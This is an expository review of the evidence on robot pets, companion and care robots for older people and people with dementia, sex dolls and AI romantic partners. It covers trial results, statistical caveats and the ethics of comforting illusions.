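People who feel affection for a robot dog but don't think it has moral claims on them probably keep it in a separate category from real dogs, so they are less likely to start resenting a real dog for needing a walk. But the same attitude means that a robot pet gives them little practice in meeting such claims. A dog's hunger gives its owner a reason to get up even when they don't want to, while nothing a robot displays gives that reason to an owner who thinks it has no welfare. The *My Aibo* phone app lets owners give the robot virtual food and water, but the robot doesn't suffer if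 they forget.

### Does caring for an animal teach patience or empathy?

There is surprisingly little controlled evidence that children learn patience or empathy from looking after real animals, though many parents believe they do. If they do, it would matter that a robot pet doesn't give them that practice.

*Propensity-score-weighted population-based study of the health benefits of dogs and cats* (Miles, Parast and colleagues, 2017) used a 2003 telephone survey of families in California. Medical News Today reports 2,236 households with a dog or cat and 2,955 without a pet. Children in the pet-owning households were in better health, but the households also differed in other ways. According to the veterinary magazine dvm360, pet owners were more likely to be white and to live in a house, and less likely to have a child who received free or reduced-price school lunches.

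To deal with this, Miles and colleagues used propensity scores. They estimated from each family's characteristics how likely it was to have a pet, then weighted the families so that those with and without pets were alike on those characteristics. After this adjustment, the health advantage of children with pets shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

The study is only indirectly relevant to patience and empathy. According to a press release published by Medical Xpress (2017), it explored whether pets improve children's health partly by improving their empathy, but the survey did not measure empathy. Parents reported their child's general health, weight, physical activity and any diagnosis of attention deficit disorder, and whether they had concerns about the child's feelings, behavior, learning or obedience. Before the adjustment, parents with pets had fewer concerns overall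 but described their children as less obedient, which would be unexpected if pets taught self-control.

*Associations Between Pet Ownership and Attitudes Toward Pets With Youth Socioemotional Outcomes* found a link between pet ownership and children's empathy, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for gender, age, ethnicity and the family's socioeconomic status. Children with warmer attitudes toward pets still reported somewhat more empathy after the same adjustment. A close bond with an animal may foster empathy in a way that ownership alone doesn't, or empathetic children may be fonder of animals to begin with.

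Some results are more favorable. *Companion animals and child development outcomes*, which used a British study of about 14,000 children, found that three-year-olds in families with a dog scored 0.24 points higher for helpful and considerate behavior (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.41), a slight difference that remained after adjustment for other factors. Because dog ownership and behavior were compared at the same age, the result cannot show which came first. *‘He’s Practising His Learned Social Skills on the Cat’*, a study of autistic children, found that those who behaved well with their pets also behaved more considerately toward people. This fits the rehearsal hypothesis, but it could also be because gentle children are gentle with both pets and people.

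An experiment could establish the direction of cause, but few families would let a researcher decide at random whether they get a dog. Therapy sessions are easier to assign, and Van Der Steen and colleagues compared them in 65 children who had autism or Down syndrome. Twenty-four children had five weekly sessions with a therapist and a dog, 21 did the same exercises with a toy robot dog called CHiP, and 20 had no therapy. The exercises included recognizing the dog's feelings and leading it through an obstacle course. Parents then rated six kinds of social skill.

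The dog group improved more on emotional attunement, which includes comforting someone who is sad, and on controlling emotions. The groups did not differ significantly on the other four scales. Several details weaken this result. Directly after the sessions, average emotional attunement had risen slightly more in the robot group than in the dog group (0.22 versus 0.15 points on a five-point scale). The dog group moved ahead only at the follow-up four to six weeks later, when about a quarter of the answers were missing. The researchers recruited the robot group separately at a later date, so the children were not randomly assigned to the robot or the dogs. One of the researchers ran all the robot sessions, while several independent therapists worked with the dogs.

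Children who care for an animal themselves might still learn something that these studies would miss. A survey that records whether a family has a dog doesn't record who feeds it, and in many homes a parent does. For now, though, nobody has clearly shown that living animals provide the moral training that children with robot pets are said to miss. The worry would be better founded if it concerned something that robots add, such as the habit of switching off a companion when it becomes boring, but that would need its own evidence.

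For older people, the case for real animals has less to do with training than with the value of caring for them. Orr, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing*, reviewed 34 studies of animals in care homes and found that residents valued caring for an animal, which helped them keep a sense of who they were. This finding rests mainly on interviews and observation, because the trials in the review were mostly small and of low quality, and most found no measurable benefit. Still, it suggests that some people would lose part of what they value in an animal if it needed no care. Some designers have responded by making robots that need care.

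### Demands that come back

A robot pet replaces the daily demands of an animal with occasional technical ones. Charging can take little effort, since even the early Aibo could find its own cradle, as Tom's Hardware's *Aibo Cures Loneliness As Well As Real Dogs* noted. The owner pays for repairs instead of vet bills, and a robot that depends on a paid online service can lose some of its abilities when the owner stops paying.

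Loss is the biggest demand of keeping a living animal that returns with a robot pet. Sony stopped making the first Aibo in 2006, so nobody could buy a new one by the time Banks and colleagues reported in 2008 that it relieved loneliness. Sony has now also stopped producing the later model, which Klumpe and colleagues tested. Sony's repair service and rehoming program give Aibo owners some protection for as long as the company chooses to run them.

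Talking robots that rely on remote servers can lose their abilities when their makers fail. Jibo, a tabletop robot for families that cost about $900, went on sale in 2017. Its maker failed the following year, and in 2019 the robots played a farewell message telling owners that the servers would soon be switched off. Embodied, the maker of a children's companion robot called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after a round of funding fell through. Moxie's conversation also ran on remote servers, so parents had to explain to young children why the robot was going to stop talking. Embodied later released software that let technically capable owners run the service themselves.

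A companion robot that relies on its maker's online service can stop working if the company goes bankrupt, while a dog does not depend on its breeder staying in business. A dog's death usually affects one household, and the owner can often see it coming, at least roughly. The end of a robot service affects every household at once and depends on the finances of a company that owners know little about. Jibo lasted less than two years, much less than most dogs live. A robot can spare its owner a pet's illness but still leave them with a loss that comes sooner and is harder to understand. Robots that run their software on board, as the makers of Familiar intend theirs to do, are less exposed to this risk, although they still need parts.

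### Who gains most

The dog's advantage in the Alabama experiment matters only to people who could keep a dog. For people who can't, the alternative to a robot is no pet at all, so the relevant comparison is between Aibo and the control group in St. Louis. That comparison favored the robot, though the result is less certain because a person accompanied Aibo. William Banks recommended robots for people who would like a living pet but can't have one.

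Illness, frailty and housing rules often prevent older people from keeping animals, as the University of Washington noted when its researchers began studying Aibo. Therapists cited by Van Der Steen and colleagues mention allergies and fear of dogs, and think a robot could also prepare a frightened child to meet a real dog. Care homes worry about hygiene and safety, and many cannot look after an animal properly. These obstacles can sometimes be overcome. In some homes in the studies that Orr and colleagues reviewed, residents kept their own cats and dogs, and a British project set out to introduce hens to six more homes. Where a home could manage a cat or a few hens, buying a robot is a choice about staff time and money. That choice may not benefit the residents who wanted something to look after.

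## Robots for older people: loneliness, human contact and dementia

Care homes and public agencies buy companion robots mainly to make older people less lonely or to calm people with dementia. There is some evidence that robots can do both. But in many of the studies a person accompanied the robot, so it is often hard to tell whether the robot or the person helped.

The trials are also small. Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh (2019), in *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, found 27 randomized trials of social robots, 12 of them with older people. The median trial had 34 participants. Only six of the 27 included a follow-up to test whether effects lasted, and none of the follow-ups went beyond 12 weeks.

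### Paro with and without its batteries

The New Zealand trial in which residents talked to Paro, the robot seal, more than to the home's dog also measured loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned 40 residents, some with dementia, to Paro sessions or to the home's ordinary activities, such as bus trips, crafts and bingo. The Paro sessions were held twice a week for 12 weeks, mostly in groups. Staff led them, encouraged residents to pass Paro around, and had topics ready in case the conversation stalled.

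The Paro group became less lonely than the control group. Murayama and Takase, who used this result to plan their own trial in Tokyo, put the difference at 7 points on the UCLA Loneliness Scale. That is a fairly large effect, but *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2021) lists only 17 people in each group, so the true difference could easily be half as big. A small group with a staff member to keep the talk going might also relieve loneliness if it passed around something other than a robot.

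A much larger Australian trial, by Moyle and colleagues, covered 415 residents with dementia in 28 care facilities. Some had Paro for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks, some had the same sessions with a Paro that had no batteries, and some had only their usual care. Most robot studies lack a comparison with an inactive robot. In both kinds of Paro session, a research assistant handed over the seal and left the resident alone with it.

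A battery-free Paro lets a trial separate the effect of the robot's movements and cries from the effect of having something soft to hold, which a comparison with usual care alone cannot do. In one such trial, residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the toy. The robot also improved mood compared with usual care. But *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* (Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed this trial among others, reports very few other differences between the robot and the toy. So the electronics mainly made the robot better at holding people's attention.

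Smaller studies point in a similar direction. A robotic cat called NeCoRo did no better than a plush cat among nine women with dementia, and Aibo did no better than a toy dog among 13 people with severe dementia. Studies this small could detect only very large differences. But in a Danish trial with 100 residents, Paro and a living dog attracted more touching, eye contact and talk than a soft toy cat.

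A Paro costs about $6,000, so it matters whether a plush toy would be enough. Two reviews report that the only cost-effectiveness study, which used the Australian data, found the toy better value, but they differ on how much better. Haltaufderheide and colleagues write that Paro was "far less cost-effective" than the plush version. Koh, Ang and Casey (2021), in *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, write that the toy offered only marginally better value. The Australian trial did not measure loneliness, so it cannot show whether a toy would also relieve it.

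### What happens when reviewers combine the trials

Abbott and colleagues combined the loneliness results from the New Zealand trial and the St. Louis trial of Aibo. Each trial had reported a significant benefit from the robot. The combined effect size was −0.51 (95% confidence interval −1.24 to 0.22), where a negative value means less loneliness.

The two significant results combined into a non-significant one because of how the reviewers pooled them. They compared scores at the end of each trial without adjusting for the groups' starting scores. Their method also widens the interval when the size of the effect differs between trials, and two small trials provide little data to narrow it. The best estimate is a medium-sized benefit, but the data are also consistent with a very large benefit or slight harm.

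*Digital bridges to social connection* (Hansen, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) pooled four newer trials and again found no significant effect overall (−0.68, 95% confidence interval −1.47 to 0.11). When it split the trials by robot type, robotic pets had a very large effect (−1.17, from −2.24 to −0.11) and conversational robots had almost none (−0.08, from −0.64 to 0.48). Despite this difference, the four trials don't support choosing a robotic pet over a conversational robot for an older person.

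One of the two "conversational robots" was Fido, a therapy chatbot without a body. Its users were 68 Polish adults aged 18 to 35, and the control group had a self-help book. The other was a talking humanoid, which researchers tested for two weeks in a trial with 24 care-home residents in Britain and Japan. The figure of −0.08 is therefore very weak evidence of how ElliQ, the talking tabletop robot, or Hyodol, the Korean talking doll, affects an 80-year-old at home.

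The result for robotic pets has similar problems. One of the two trials gave a robot cat to dialysis patients in Turkey, whose average age was 64, for 20 minutes during treatment. In the other, people with mild dementia in Taiwan met six times to touch Paro, talk to it and take part in group discussions. The benefit was still present four months later, which is unusual in this field, but the control group received only usual care, with no extra meetings. Hansen and colleagues also found that group psychological programs without robots, such as online laughter therapy, reduced loneliness (−0.34), so the company of the group probably accounts for some of the Taiwanese result.

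Far more people can afford robotic cats and dogs, at $110 to $130 each, than can afford Paro. Koh and colleagues found only one study that had measured the effect of these cheaper robots on loneliness. In that study, 216 older adults living at home were given the robots and reported feeling less lonely after one month and again after two. The study compared the same people before and after they received the robots, and many of them dropped out.

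### The human operators in the Tokyo trial

The Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo is some of the best evidence for people living at home. The benefit was 3.1 points, less than half of the 7 points that Murayama and Takase had planned the trial to detect. They took the 7-point figure from the New Zealand study and regarded it as a meaningful difference. Psychological well-being also improved, by 1.9 points on a 25-point scale, but there was no significant effect on depression.

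Human operators wrote the robot's conversational replies, so it is debatable whether this was a trial of a robot. Only the reminders, quizzes and morning and evening activities ran automatically. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day.

Reviewers disagree about whether to include trials in which staff operated the robot. Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh accepted them because they wanted to know what robot-delivered help achieves. Haltaufderheide and colleagues excluded them, reasoning that the user isn't really interacting with a device. The second view seems closer to the truth for Murayama and Takase's study, which tested a round-the-clock correspondence service that used a robot as its mailbox.

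That service still resembled a companion robot in that the operators were always available and it was their job to be sympathetic, so participants got human replies without most of the demands a friend would make. Researchers would have to compare the service with the same operators on an ordinary phone to learn what the robot added, and compare the operators with a language model to learn whether a machine could do their job.

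A later analysis by the same researchers, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, looked at who improved most. Loneliness fell more among people who had less contact with friends and relatives beforehand, by about 2 extra points for each step down a three-step scale of contact. This is consistent with the service mainly helping people who had no other company. But the analysis had no control group, so Murayama and Takase offer this only as a hypothesis for future trials.

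Another result of the analysis is hard to reconcile with the original trial. After adjustment for other characteristics, people who got the robot straight away improved by about 3 points less than people who got it after the waiting period. Before adjustment, the first group had improved more. Its average improvement was 3.7 points, and the second group's must have been about 1.5, since the average for everyone was 2.6. Adjustment can reverse a comparison like this, but the researchers find the result difficult to explain, which is a reason not to use the analysis to decide who should get a robot.

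The table lists the main controlled loneliness studies with older people and what else the robot groups received.

| Study | Robot | What came with it | Comparison group | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 40 residents | Paro | Staff-led group meetings | Ordinary activities and outings | Fell more with the robot |
| St. Louis, 38 or 42 residents | Aibo | A weekly visitor who did not join in | No visits | Fell more with the robot |
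| Taiwan, 120 people with mild dementia | Paro | Group discussions | Usual care | Fell more with the robot |
| Britain and Japan, 24 residents | Talking humanoid | Unlimited use for two weeks | Usual care | No significant change |
| Tokyo, 73 people living alone | BOCCO emo | Human operators at all hours | No service | Fell more with the robot |

In every study where loneliness fell, the robot sessions also involved contact with people. The talking humanoid's sessions did not, and its trial found no drop in loneliness, but the trial was so small that it could easily have missed a real benefit.

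### The 95% figure for ElliQ

The most widely quoted number about robots and loneliness is a "95% reduction in loneliness" in a New York pilot of ElliQ with more than 800 people. The International Council on Active Aging reported it in a news item, *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023). The State Office for the Aging began piloting ElliQ among socially isolated older people in 2022 and announced in August 2023 that it would continue.

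Such a reduction would be impossible on the UCLA scale, where scores run from 20 to 80 and so can fall by at most 75%. Fortune (2023) has a more plausible version from Greg Olsen, the agency's acting director, who said that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness. The number is therefore the share of users who felt any improvement, whether slight or life-changing.

In *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024), ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, repeats the claim of a 95% reduction in loneliness. It explains the figure by saying that people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day and that 75% of their interactions concerned social, physical or mental well-being. These are measures of use, and a very lonely person might use the robot often and stay lonely. The company does not name a questionnaire there, give any scores from before ElliQ arrived or mention a comparison group.

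Intuition Robotics sent one of its own surveys to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and 173 completed it, according to the company's *The Results Are In*. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports that 80% of respondents agreed they felt less lonely. That is about 138 people, or half of those the company approached. The survey excluded anyone who had given up on ElliQ within a month.

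These figures suggest that many people who keep ElliQ like it and think it helps them. But the figures can't show how many would have felt better without it, because there was no comparison group. People who have just received a robot from a state agency may also feel obliged to sound grateful.

New York missed a chance to test whether the robots affect loneliness. The agency planned to hand out 834 of them. If it had randomly chosen half of the applicants to get their robot a few months later, as Murayama and Takase did in Tokyo, it would have had a loneliness trial several times larger than any in the table.

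ElliQ is also less easy company than its publicity implies, since even a robot that never argues can cause friction by talking too much. Some users find its habit of starting conversations annoying. In various studies, people have described such talkative robots as rude, intrusive or patronizing, or have felt that the robots threatened their independence.

### More human contact or less?

A robot that relieves loneliness could increase the time people spend with each other, reduce it or leave it unchanged. In 2006 Cory Kidd, Will Taggart and Sherry Turkle presented Paro as a robot that could encourage older people to interact with one another, a hopeful possibility called the mediator effect.

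There is a good deal of evidence from care homes that companion robots can encourage contact between people. In New Zealand, more residents joined in conversation during sessions with Paro than during sessions with a dog or ordinary activities. The interviews and observations that Abbott and colleagues reviewed contain many similar reports. Staff joked with residents about the robot, and thought that talking to it gave some residents the confidence to talk to other people. One therapist saw a woman who could no longer speak touch her husband's hand while they both stroked Paro.

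Most of these observations come from settings where people already had somebody to talk to. Three studies in Haltaufderheide and colleagues' review found more social behavior or engagement when people used Paro in groups, but individual sessions in a similar setting did not produce the same gain. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of physical robots. Of the 22 that specified whether a facilitator was present, 20 had one. The social benefits seen in groups may not extend to a person alone with a robot, who has nobody to discuss it with.

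There is less evidence about people living at home. Koh and colleagues describe interviews in which older people said they had taken their robotic pets out in public and met people through them. Murayama and Takase asked participants in Tokyo how often they met or phoned friends and relatives, and found no significant difference between the groups after four weeks. This result doesn't support either the idea that relief from loneliness frees people to socialize or the idea that it keeps them at home, but four weeks with 68 people is a weak test of both.

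The opposite fear is that a robot gives families and staff an excuse to stay away. Turkle observed that families find it easier to leave a parent who is playing with a robot. This is plausible, but hardly anyone has tested it, and none of the randomized trials in Abbott and colleagues' review counted relatives' visits. One family member told researchers that a visit was easier with a dog or the seal in the room, because the resident concentrated on it instead of repeating herself. An easier visit might lead that relative to come back sooner, or to leave earlier without feeling guilty.

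Some comments from staff are a little worrying. Abbott and colleagues report that some care staff believed Paro gave residents a sense of belonging and "replaced family". Staff also thought the robots were especially useful for residents who spent most of their time alone or didn't join in the home's activities. If those residents had nobody to visit them, the robot didn't replace any visits. But a home may feel less pressure to find them visitors once they have a robot.

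Supporters of care robots often reply that robots free staff to spend more time on good care. Haltaufderheide and colleagues call this the double-benefit argument. Its premises are that there will soon be too few carers for a growing number of old people, that robots can take over some of the work, and that users will be no worse off and perhaps better off. If all of these were true, nearly everyone would gain.

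Haltaufderheide and colleagues tested the double-benefit argument by reviewing 39 reports that compared a device with an alternative or compared users before and after. They found reasonable evidence that Paro improves the well-being of some people in some settings. They found no evidence that robots had relieved staff of tasks, or that staff had used any time saved for other care, although ten of the studies had referred to the argument. The review did not cover whether staff felt relieved, and some may have.

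The two benefits may also be hard to get at once. Paro seems to work best in a group or with someone to guide the session, which takes staff time. Leaving a resident alone with Paro saves that time but probably loses the conversation. Haltaufderheide and colleagues suspect that robots mostly change carers' work, turning carers into mediators and supervisors of the machine. A home that buys a robot to save labor will therefore be tempted to leave residents alone with it, which is the use with the least evidence behind it.

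The evidence of savings is better when the robot has a narrower job. In a trial with 60 people recovering at home after a hospital stay for chronic lung disease, a robot called iRobi improved adherence to treatment and produced a net saving. But success at reminding people to take their medicine is not evidence that a robot can keep them company.

### Dementia and the comforting illusion

Robots have a somewhat better record of calming people with dementia than of relieving loneliness. Abbott and colleagues put Paro's effect on agitation at −0.32 (95% confidence interval −0.61 to −0.04), and Lu and colleagues put it at −0.37 (−0.64 to −0.10), based on three trials. Neither review found a significant improvement in quality of life. Even a modest reduction in agitation is useful, because the usual alternative is antipsychotic medication, which research has linked to a higher death rate.

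But some people get worse. In a small Australian trial, residents with mid- to late-stage dementia wandered more during weeks with Paro than during weeks with a reading group. Researchers who analyzed video from the larger Australian trial suggested restricting Paro to people with low to moderate agitation. Others concluded that pushing a robot on someone who isn't interested can cause agitation.

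Dementia also changes the effect of simulated need, because someone with dementia may not know that a robot isn't really hungry. Wang and colleagues reviewed studies covering 558 people, in which participants asked about feeding a robotic cat, letting it out and emptying its litter box. When a baby-like robot called Hiro cried, one participant thought it was hungry and said, "I can't breastfeed him." Another appeared to check its diaper. When staff removed a robotic dog to clean it and change its battery, a resident screamed and went looking for it.

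Several people became distressed because they thought a meowing robot wanted something they couldn't provide. Koh and colleagues describe residents who refused a robotic cat because they didn't want the responsibility, and a man who asked for a cage and a collar and grew frustrated by what he saw as his duty to look after the cat. Others thought a robotic cat was falling when it rolled onto its back.

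For these people the robot was no easier than an animal, and in one respect it was harder. A real cat that meows for food stops when someone feeds it, but the robot can't be fed. A feature that makes the robot more engaging for one resident can give another a task they can't finish.

It is less clear how many people with dementia are deceived in a strict sense. Some philosophers call a robot deceptive whenever its appearance or behavior gives a misleading impression, which would cover most robotic pets. Others use the word only when the design leads someone to believe that the robot is a real person or animal. In the studies, people often shifted between believing a robot was a machine and believing it was alive. One man told Paro that he loved it and, while scratching its tummy, remarked, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." Another participant thought a robotic cat was a machine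 on some days and a real cat on others, depending partly on its purring and breathing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the available studies can't establish which design features produce false beliefs.

Staff also contribute to these beliefs. Only seven of the 26 studies described how staff or researchers introduced the robot. In four they said it was a robot, in two they left the matter open, and in one they treated it as a human baby. During sessions, some facilitators encouraged the illusion, for instance by telling a man that Paro liked him. Others got a person out of bed in the morning by saying the cat was waiting. No study reported explaining the truth to participants afterward.

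The case for allowing the illusion starts with the untruths that good carers already tell. Wang and colleagues mention a man whose wife became upset every time he said goodbye. He began telling her that he was going shopping, and she felt reassured that he would soon be back. Many ethicists accept such untruths in some cases. Dresser ranks responses from distraction and redirection, which leave a false belief alone, to outright lies, which are acceptable only as a last resort to protect someone from harm. By that standard, letting a contented woman keep believing that the robot cat in her lap is alive seems fairly mild. Correcting her might upset her, and she might forget the correction by the next day.

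Koh and colleagues also argue from fairness that people with disabilities should have the chance to exercise certain basic capacities, including relating to others. If a robot helps someone with dementia do that, they think the gain can outweigh the risk of a false belief.

Critics such as Sharkey and Sharkey hold that creating the illusion of a mind in a robot is deceptive in itself, even if nobody means any harm. Even someone who rejects that view can see a difference between a robot and the man who tells his wife he is going shopping. He knows her, can watch how she reacts and can change his story, whereas a robotic cat meows the same way whether a resident finds it soothing or alarming. People with dementia have also had little say, since carers and researchers usually decide for them which deceptions are acceptable.

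The case for the illusion also depends on how much good it does. If a Paro without batteries, which neither moves nor cries, calms people nearly as well as a working one, then the imitation of life has to be justified by the extra attention it attracts. That may be enough for a withdrawn resident who responds to little else, but it is a weak reason to use the working robot with someone who already worries about whether the animal has eaten. A soft toy can mislead people too, but it doesn't keep moving and crying as if it needed something.

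Telling people with dementia from the start that a companion robot is a robot may not spoil the benefit. In a Swedish study, carers introduced a robotic cat called JustoCat as a robot and showed people with severe dementia how to make it purr. The carers still thought it improved the participants' quality of life, but the study had only four participants and no control group, so this is weak evidence. Koh and colleagues also recommend introducing the robot as a robot and advise carers not to call it a real animal. This seems a sensible default, as long as carers don't feel obliged to argue with someone who later decides that the cat is alive.

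Telling a person that the cat is a robot won't help if they forget and then hear it crying. In one of the studies that Koh and colleagues reviewed, relatives dealt with this by switching the robot off. They might have been able to leave it on if its maker had let them turn off the meow separately from the purr.

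## Dolls, robots and virtual partners built to an owner's ideal

The buyer of a sex doll picks its face and body, and someone who sets up an AI partner can usually write its personality as well. Dog owners, by contrast, accept their pet's temperament more or less as it comes, and buyers of a robotic cat all get the same cat. A custom doll or AI partner is made to suit one person, and in principle it can't refuse, argue or leave.

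Unlike a doll, an AI partner sometimes refuses its user, because the company that runs it sets limits. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romances with chatbots, and 13 had had conflicts with their companion. One woman told hers that she loved it, and it replied that she should love someone in the real world. She kept asking for three or four days until it agreed to be her partner. A companion that refuses and then gives in to persistence arguably teaches a worse lesson about refusal than one that never refuses. But this is one person's experience with a chatbot, and it doesn't show how she treats people.

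Companions in these romances also rarely abandon their users, at least while the company keeps the software running. Seven of the 16 users had broken up with their companion, and five later went back to it, which a human ex-partner might not have allowed.

### The argument about entitlement

Kathleen Richardson, a scholar and activist who runs the Campaign Against Sex Robots, is the best-known opponent of sex robots. *A methodological reckoning for the empirical study*, a critique of research methods in this field, reports that Richardson opposes making such robots at all, arguing that their existence promotes misogyny and violence against women. Richardson compares them with prostitution, in which, on this view, the buyer can disregard the other person's feelings. With a robot, that disregard would be complete, because a robot has no known feelings.

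Harper, Lievesley and Wanless (2022), in *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals*, explain how owning a sex doll might lead to harm, though they are skeptical that it does. Sex with a doll is available on demand, so its owner may come to expect that his arousal should always lead to sex. He may then start to see sexual access to women as a right. Research on other groups of men supports the last step, from belief to behavior, because sexual entitlement predicts reoffending among men convicted of sexual offenses. The middle step is doubtful because it assumes that a man will apply to women what he has come to expect from a doll.

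According to Harper and colleagues, the philosopher John Danaher's reply is that makers should abandon the "unsophisticated" porn-star look and build robots that represent women more realistically, in behavior as well as in body. If the harm comes from how the machines portray women, a different portrayal might remove it. But the proportions of popular dolls match features that men in many cultures find attractive, so it is unclear who would buy the realistic version. Realistic behavior would also have to include refusing, which would remove part of what some customers pay for.

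Kate Devlin, a computer scientist who wrote *Turned On* (2018), also opposes a ban but wants designers to move away from copying women's bodies. If a device doesn't look like a woman, its user has less reason to treat it and a woman alike. Her proposal addresses the worry about sex toys better than the worry about artificial partners, because someone who wants a girlfriend has little use for an abstract object.

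Others defend dolls as a safe outlet for men who might otherwise act on coercive desires. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on pornography. Sexual violence fell in many Western countries as pornography use rose, which is evidence against a large harmful effect. But much else changed in those countries over the same period, and watching pornography differs from owning a life-sized doll for years.

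The entitlement argument also assumes that owners treat dolls as compliant objects, but many don't. *Of Dolls and Men* (Su, Lazar and colleagues, 2019) analyzed posts and photographs from a forum of doll users and found that they attributed agency to their dolls. A man who imagines that his doll has wishes is not simply practicing disregard, though he does decide what those wishes are.

### What doll owners report

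Harper and colleagues surveyed 158 men who owned adult-form sex dolls and 135 men who did not. The men answered questionnaires on personality, emotional life, beliefs about women and sexual fantasies. To measure how inclined the men were to sexual aggression, the researchers gave them short descriptions of harassment and assault and asked how likely they would be to do the same, and how arousing and enjoyable they would find it.

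The two groups were alike on most measures. Owners were no more anxious or avoidant in close relationships, and no more narcissistic or antisocial. They reported fewer signs of emotional instability, but were somewhat more likely to endorse sexual entitlement and to see women as sex objects or as "unknowable", meaning deceptive and hard to understand.

The paper's summary also states that owners scored lower on proclivity to sexual aggression, which is true only after statistical adjustment. The table gives the average scores and the odds ratio from a model that included all the measures at once. An odds ratio below 1 means that men with higher scores were less likely to be owners if their other scores were the same.

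| Measure (scale) | Owners | Non-owners | Effect size (d) | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proclivity to sexual aggression (1–7) | 1.74 | 1.82 | 0.08 lower, not significant | 0.52 (0.31 to 0.87) |
| Sexual entitlement (1–5) | 2.10 | 1.95 | 0.33 higher | 1.55 (0.59 to 4.10) |
| Women as sex objects (1–5) | 2.12 | 1.89 | 0.33 higher | 1.11 (0.55 to 2.23) |
| Women as unknowable (1–5) | 2.88 | 2.63 | 0.30 higher | 1.79 (0.99 to 3.21) |

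Before adjustment, owners score slightly higher on entitlement and no lower on aggression. After adjustment, they score lower on aggression, and the differences in entitlement and objectification are no longer significant. Either side of the debate can cite the set of results it prefers, but combining the entitlement result from one set with the aggression result from the other is inconsistent.

The unadjusted scores seem better for comparing owners with other men. The model controls for factors such as coercive fantasies and beliefs about women, which are closely related to aggression and which a doll might itself have changed. If dolls made men more entitled, and entitlement made them more aggressive, adjusting for entitlement would hide the harm critics have in mind.

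Even the unadjusted differences are uncertain. Answers to the entitlement questions were only weakly related to one another (a reliability of about 0.5, where researchers usually want at least 0.7), so it is unclear what the questions measured. Harper and colleagues also compared the groups on 18 psychological measures without correcting for the number of tests. When there is no real difference, about one comparison in 20 comes out significant by chance. Four of the 18 were significant, so they are probably not all due to chance, but one of them easily could be.

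The German researchers Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss compared 104 owners who regarded their doll as a sex toy with 113 who regarded it as a partner. The partner group was moderately more hostile toward women. Dolan (2022) reports in *Researchers “astonished” by the number of individuals who consider sex dolls* that, within this group, owners who attributed more human traits to the doll were also slightly more hostile and more inclined to see women as objects. The toy group showed no such link.

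This result counts against the idea that treating a machine as a person at least keeps up good habits. It also counts slightly against the idea that treating a woman-shaped object as a thing teaches contempt, because the men who most plainly did so were the less hostile group.

Desbuleux and Fuss also asked owners whether using dolls had changed their image of women. About 70% said it hadn't, 6% said it had improved and 2.3% said it had worsened. Nearly 10% said they had become less interested in women. The medical news site DocCheck, citing the researchers' press release, adds that almost 24% said their behavior toward women had changed. It also reports that men who lived with a doll as a partner, in particular, felt more independent of women and less interested in a real relationship.

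If these owners are right about themselves, owning a doll more often leads men to lose interest in women than to despise them. In the comparison-level model, this would fit the doll serving as an attractive alternative to a partner. A man who loses interest might be no danger to anyone but still be much less likely to look for a relationship.

### Why neither survey shows that dolls changed anyone

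Both surveys questioned people once, after the owners already had their dolls, so nobody knows what the owners were like before.

Doll owners differ from other men in ways that could easily affect their opinions of women. In Harper and colleagues' survey, 20% of the owners were separated or divorced, compared with 3% of the non-owners. A bitter divorce could lead a man both to decide that women are unknowable and to buy a doll. The owners were also unpaid volunteers from online forums, more than half of them American, while the non-owners were paid members of a survey website, most of them British.

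These problems could hide harm as easily as exaggerate it. The advertisement told owners that the survey would test whether society's beliefs about them were accurate, which gave them a good reason to appear harmless. A man who had given up his doll, perhaps because he disliked its effect on him, would also be less likely to read the forum.

The same survey would have allowed a better comparison, between owners and the men without dolls who said they were interested in owning one. These were 39% of the non-owners, or about 53 men, and they probably resemble owners more than the other non-owners do. If owners were more entitled than these men, self-selection would be a weaker explanation, although the two groups could still differ in income, living arrangements or strength of interest.

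Desbuleux and Fuss included no non-owners, so their study can't show the effects of owning a doll. It also can't show that regarding a doll as a partner is worse than regarding it as a toy, because the men chose for themselves how to regard it. A man who already resents women may prefer a partner who can't answer back, or repeated rejection may cause both the resentment and the attachment to the doll.

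The study's statistical analysis suggested that attributing human traits to a doll led to objectifying women, which led to hostility. But the researchers took that order from their theory, and because they collected the answers at one time, the data could fit the reverse order just as well. Desbuleux told Dolan that the cause was unclear, that dolls might merely reflect a society that already objectifies women, and that researchers needed to follow owners over time.

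### Changed standards among people with AI partners

Interviews can't settle what causes what either, but they let people describe how their standards changed. Most of this evidence concerns chatbots.

All 16 participants in Chen and Hiniker's study had been in a romance with a chatbot, and several thought it had given them unrealistic standards. One man said he now wanted a partner who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this wasn't realistic. He explained that he had created his companion himself and that it accepted him unconditionally. Another treated the chatbot Grok as "the perfect model" and said that comparing people with it made their faults easier to notice. A woman whose companion played a multimillionaire with a sports car said it had briefly made such men seem easy to find.

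The first of these is closest to what critics of sex robots fear. It came from someone using ordinary ChatGPT, so the effect may not require a body.

But some of the raised standards look like improvements. One woman's former boyfriend had never listened to her, and the chatbot made her realize that she wanted a partner who did. Another decided to avoid possessive men after dealing with a possessive character. A higher comparison level harms someone only if it exceeds what a decent partner can provide, or if it concerns something nobody should want, such as obedience.

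Other participants said they had practiced skills that they then used with people. One woman called her companion "a trial run" and said its encouragement had helped her make friends when she started college. Another had learned to say when she was upset instead of exploding later. A third said she had become more patient with angry people but found it harder to comfort anyone, because she was so used to being comforted.

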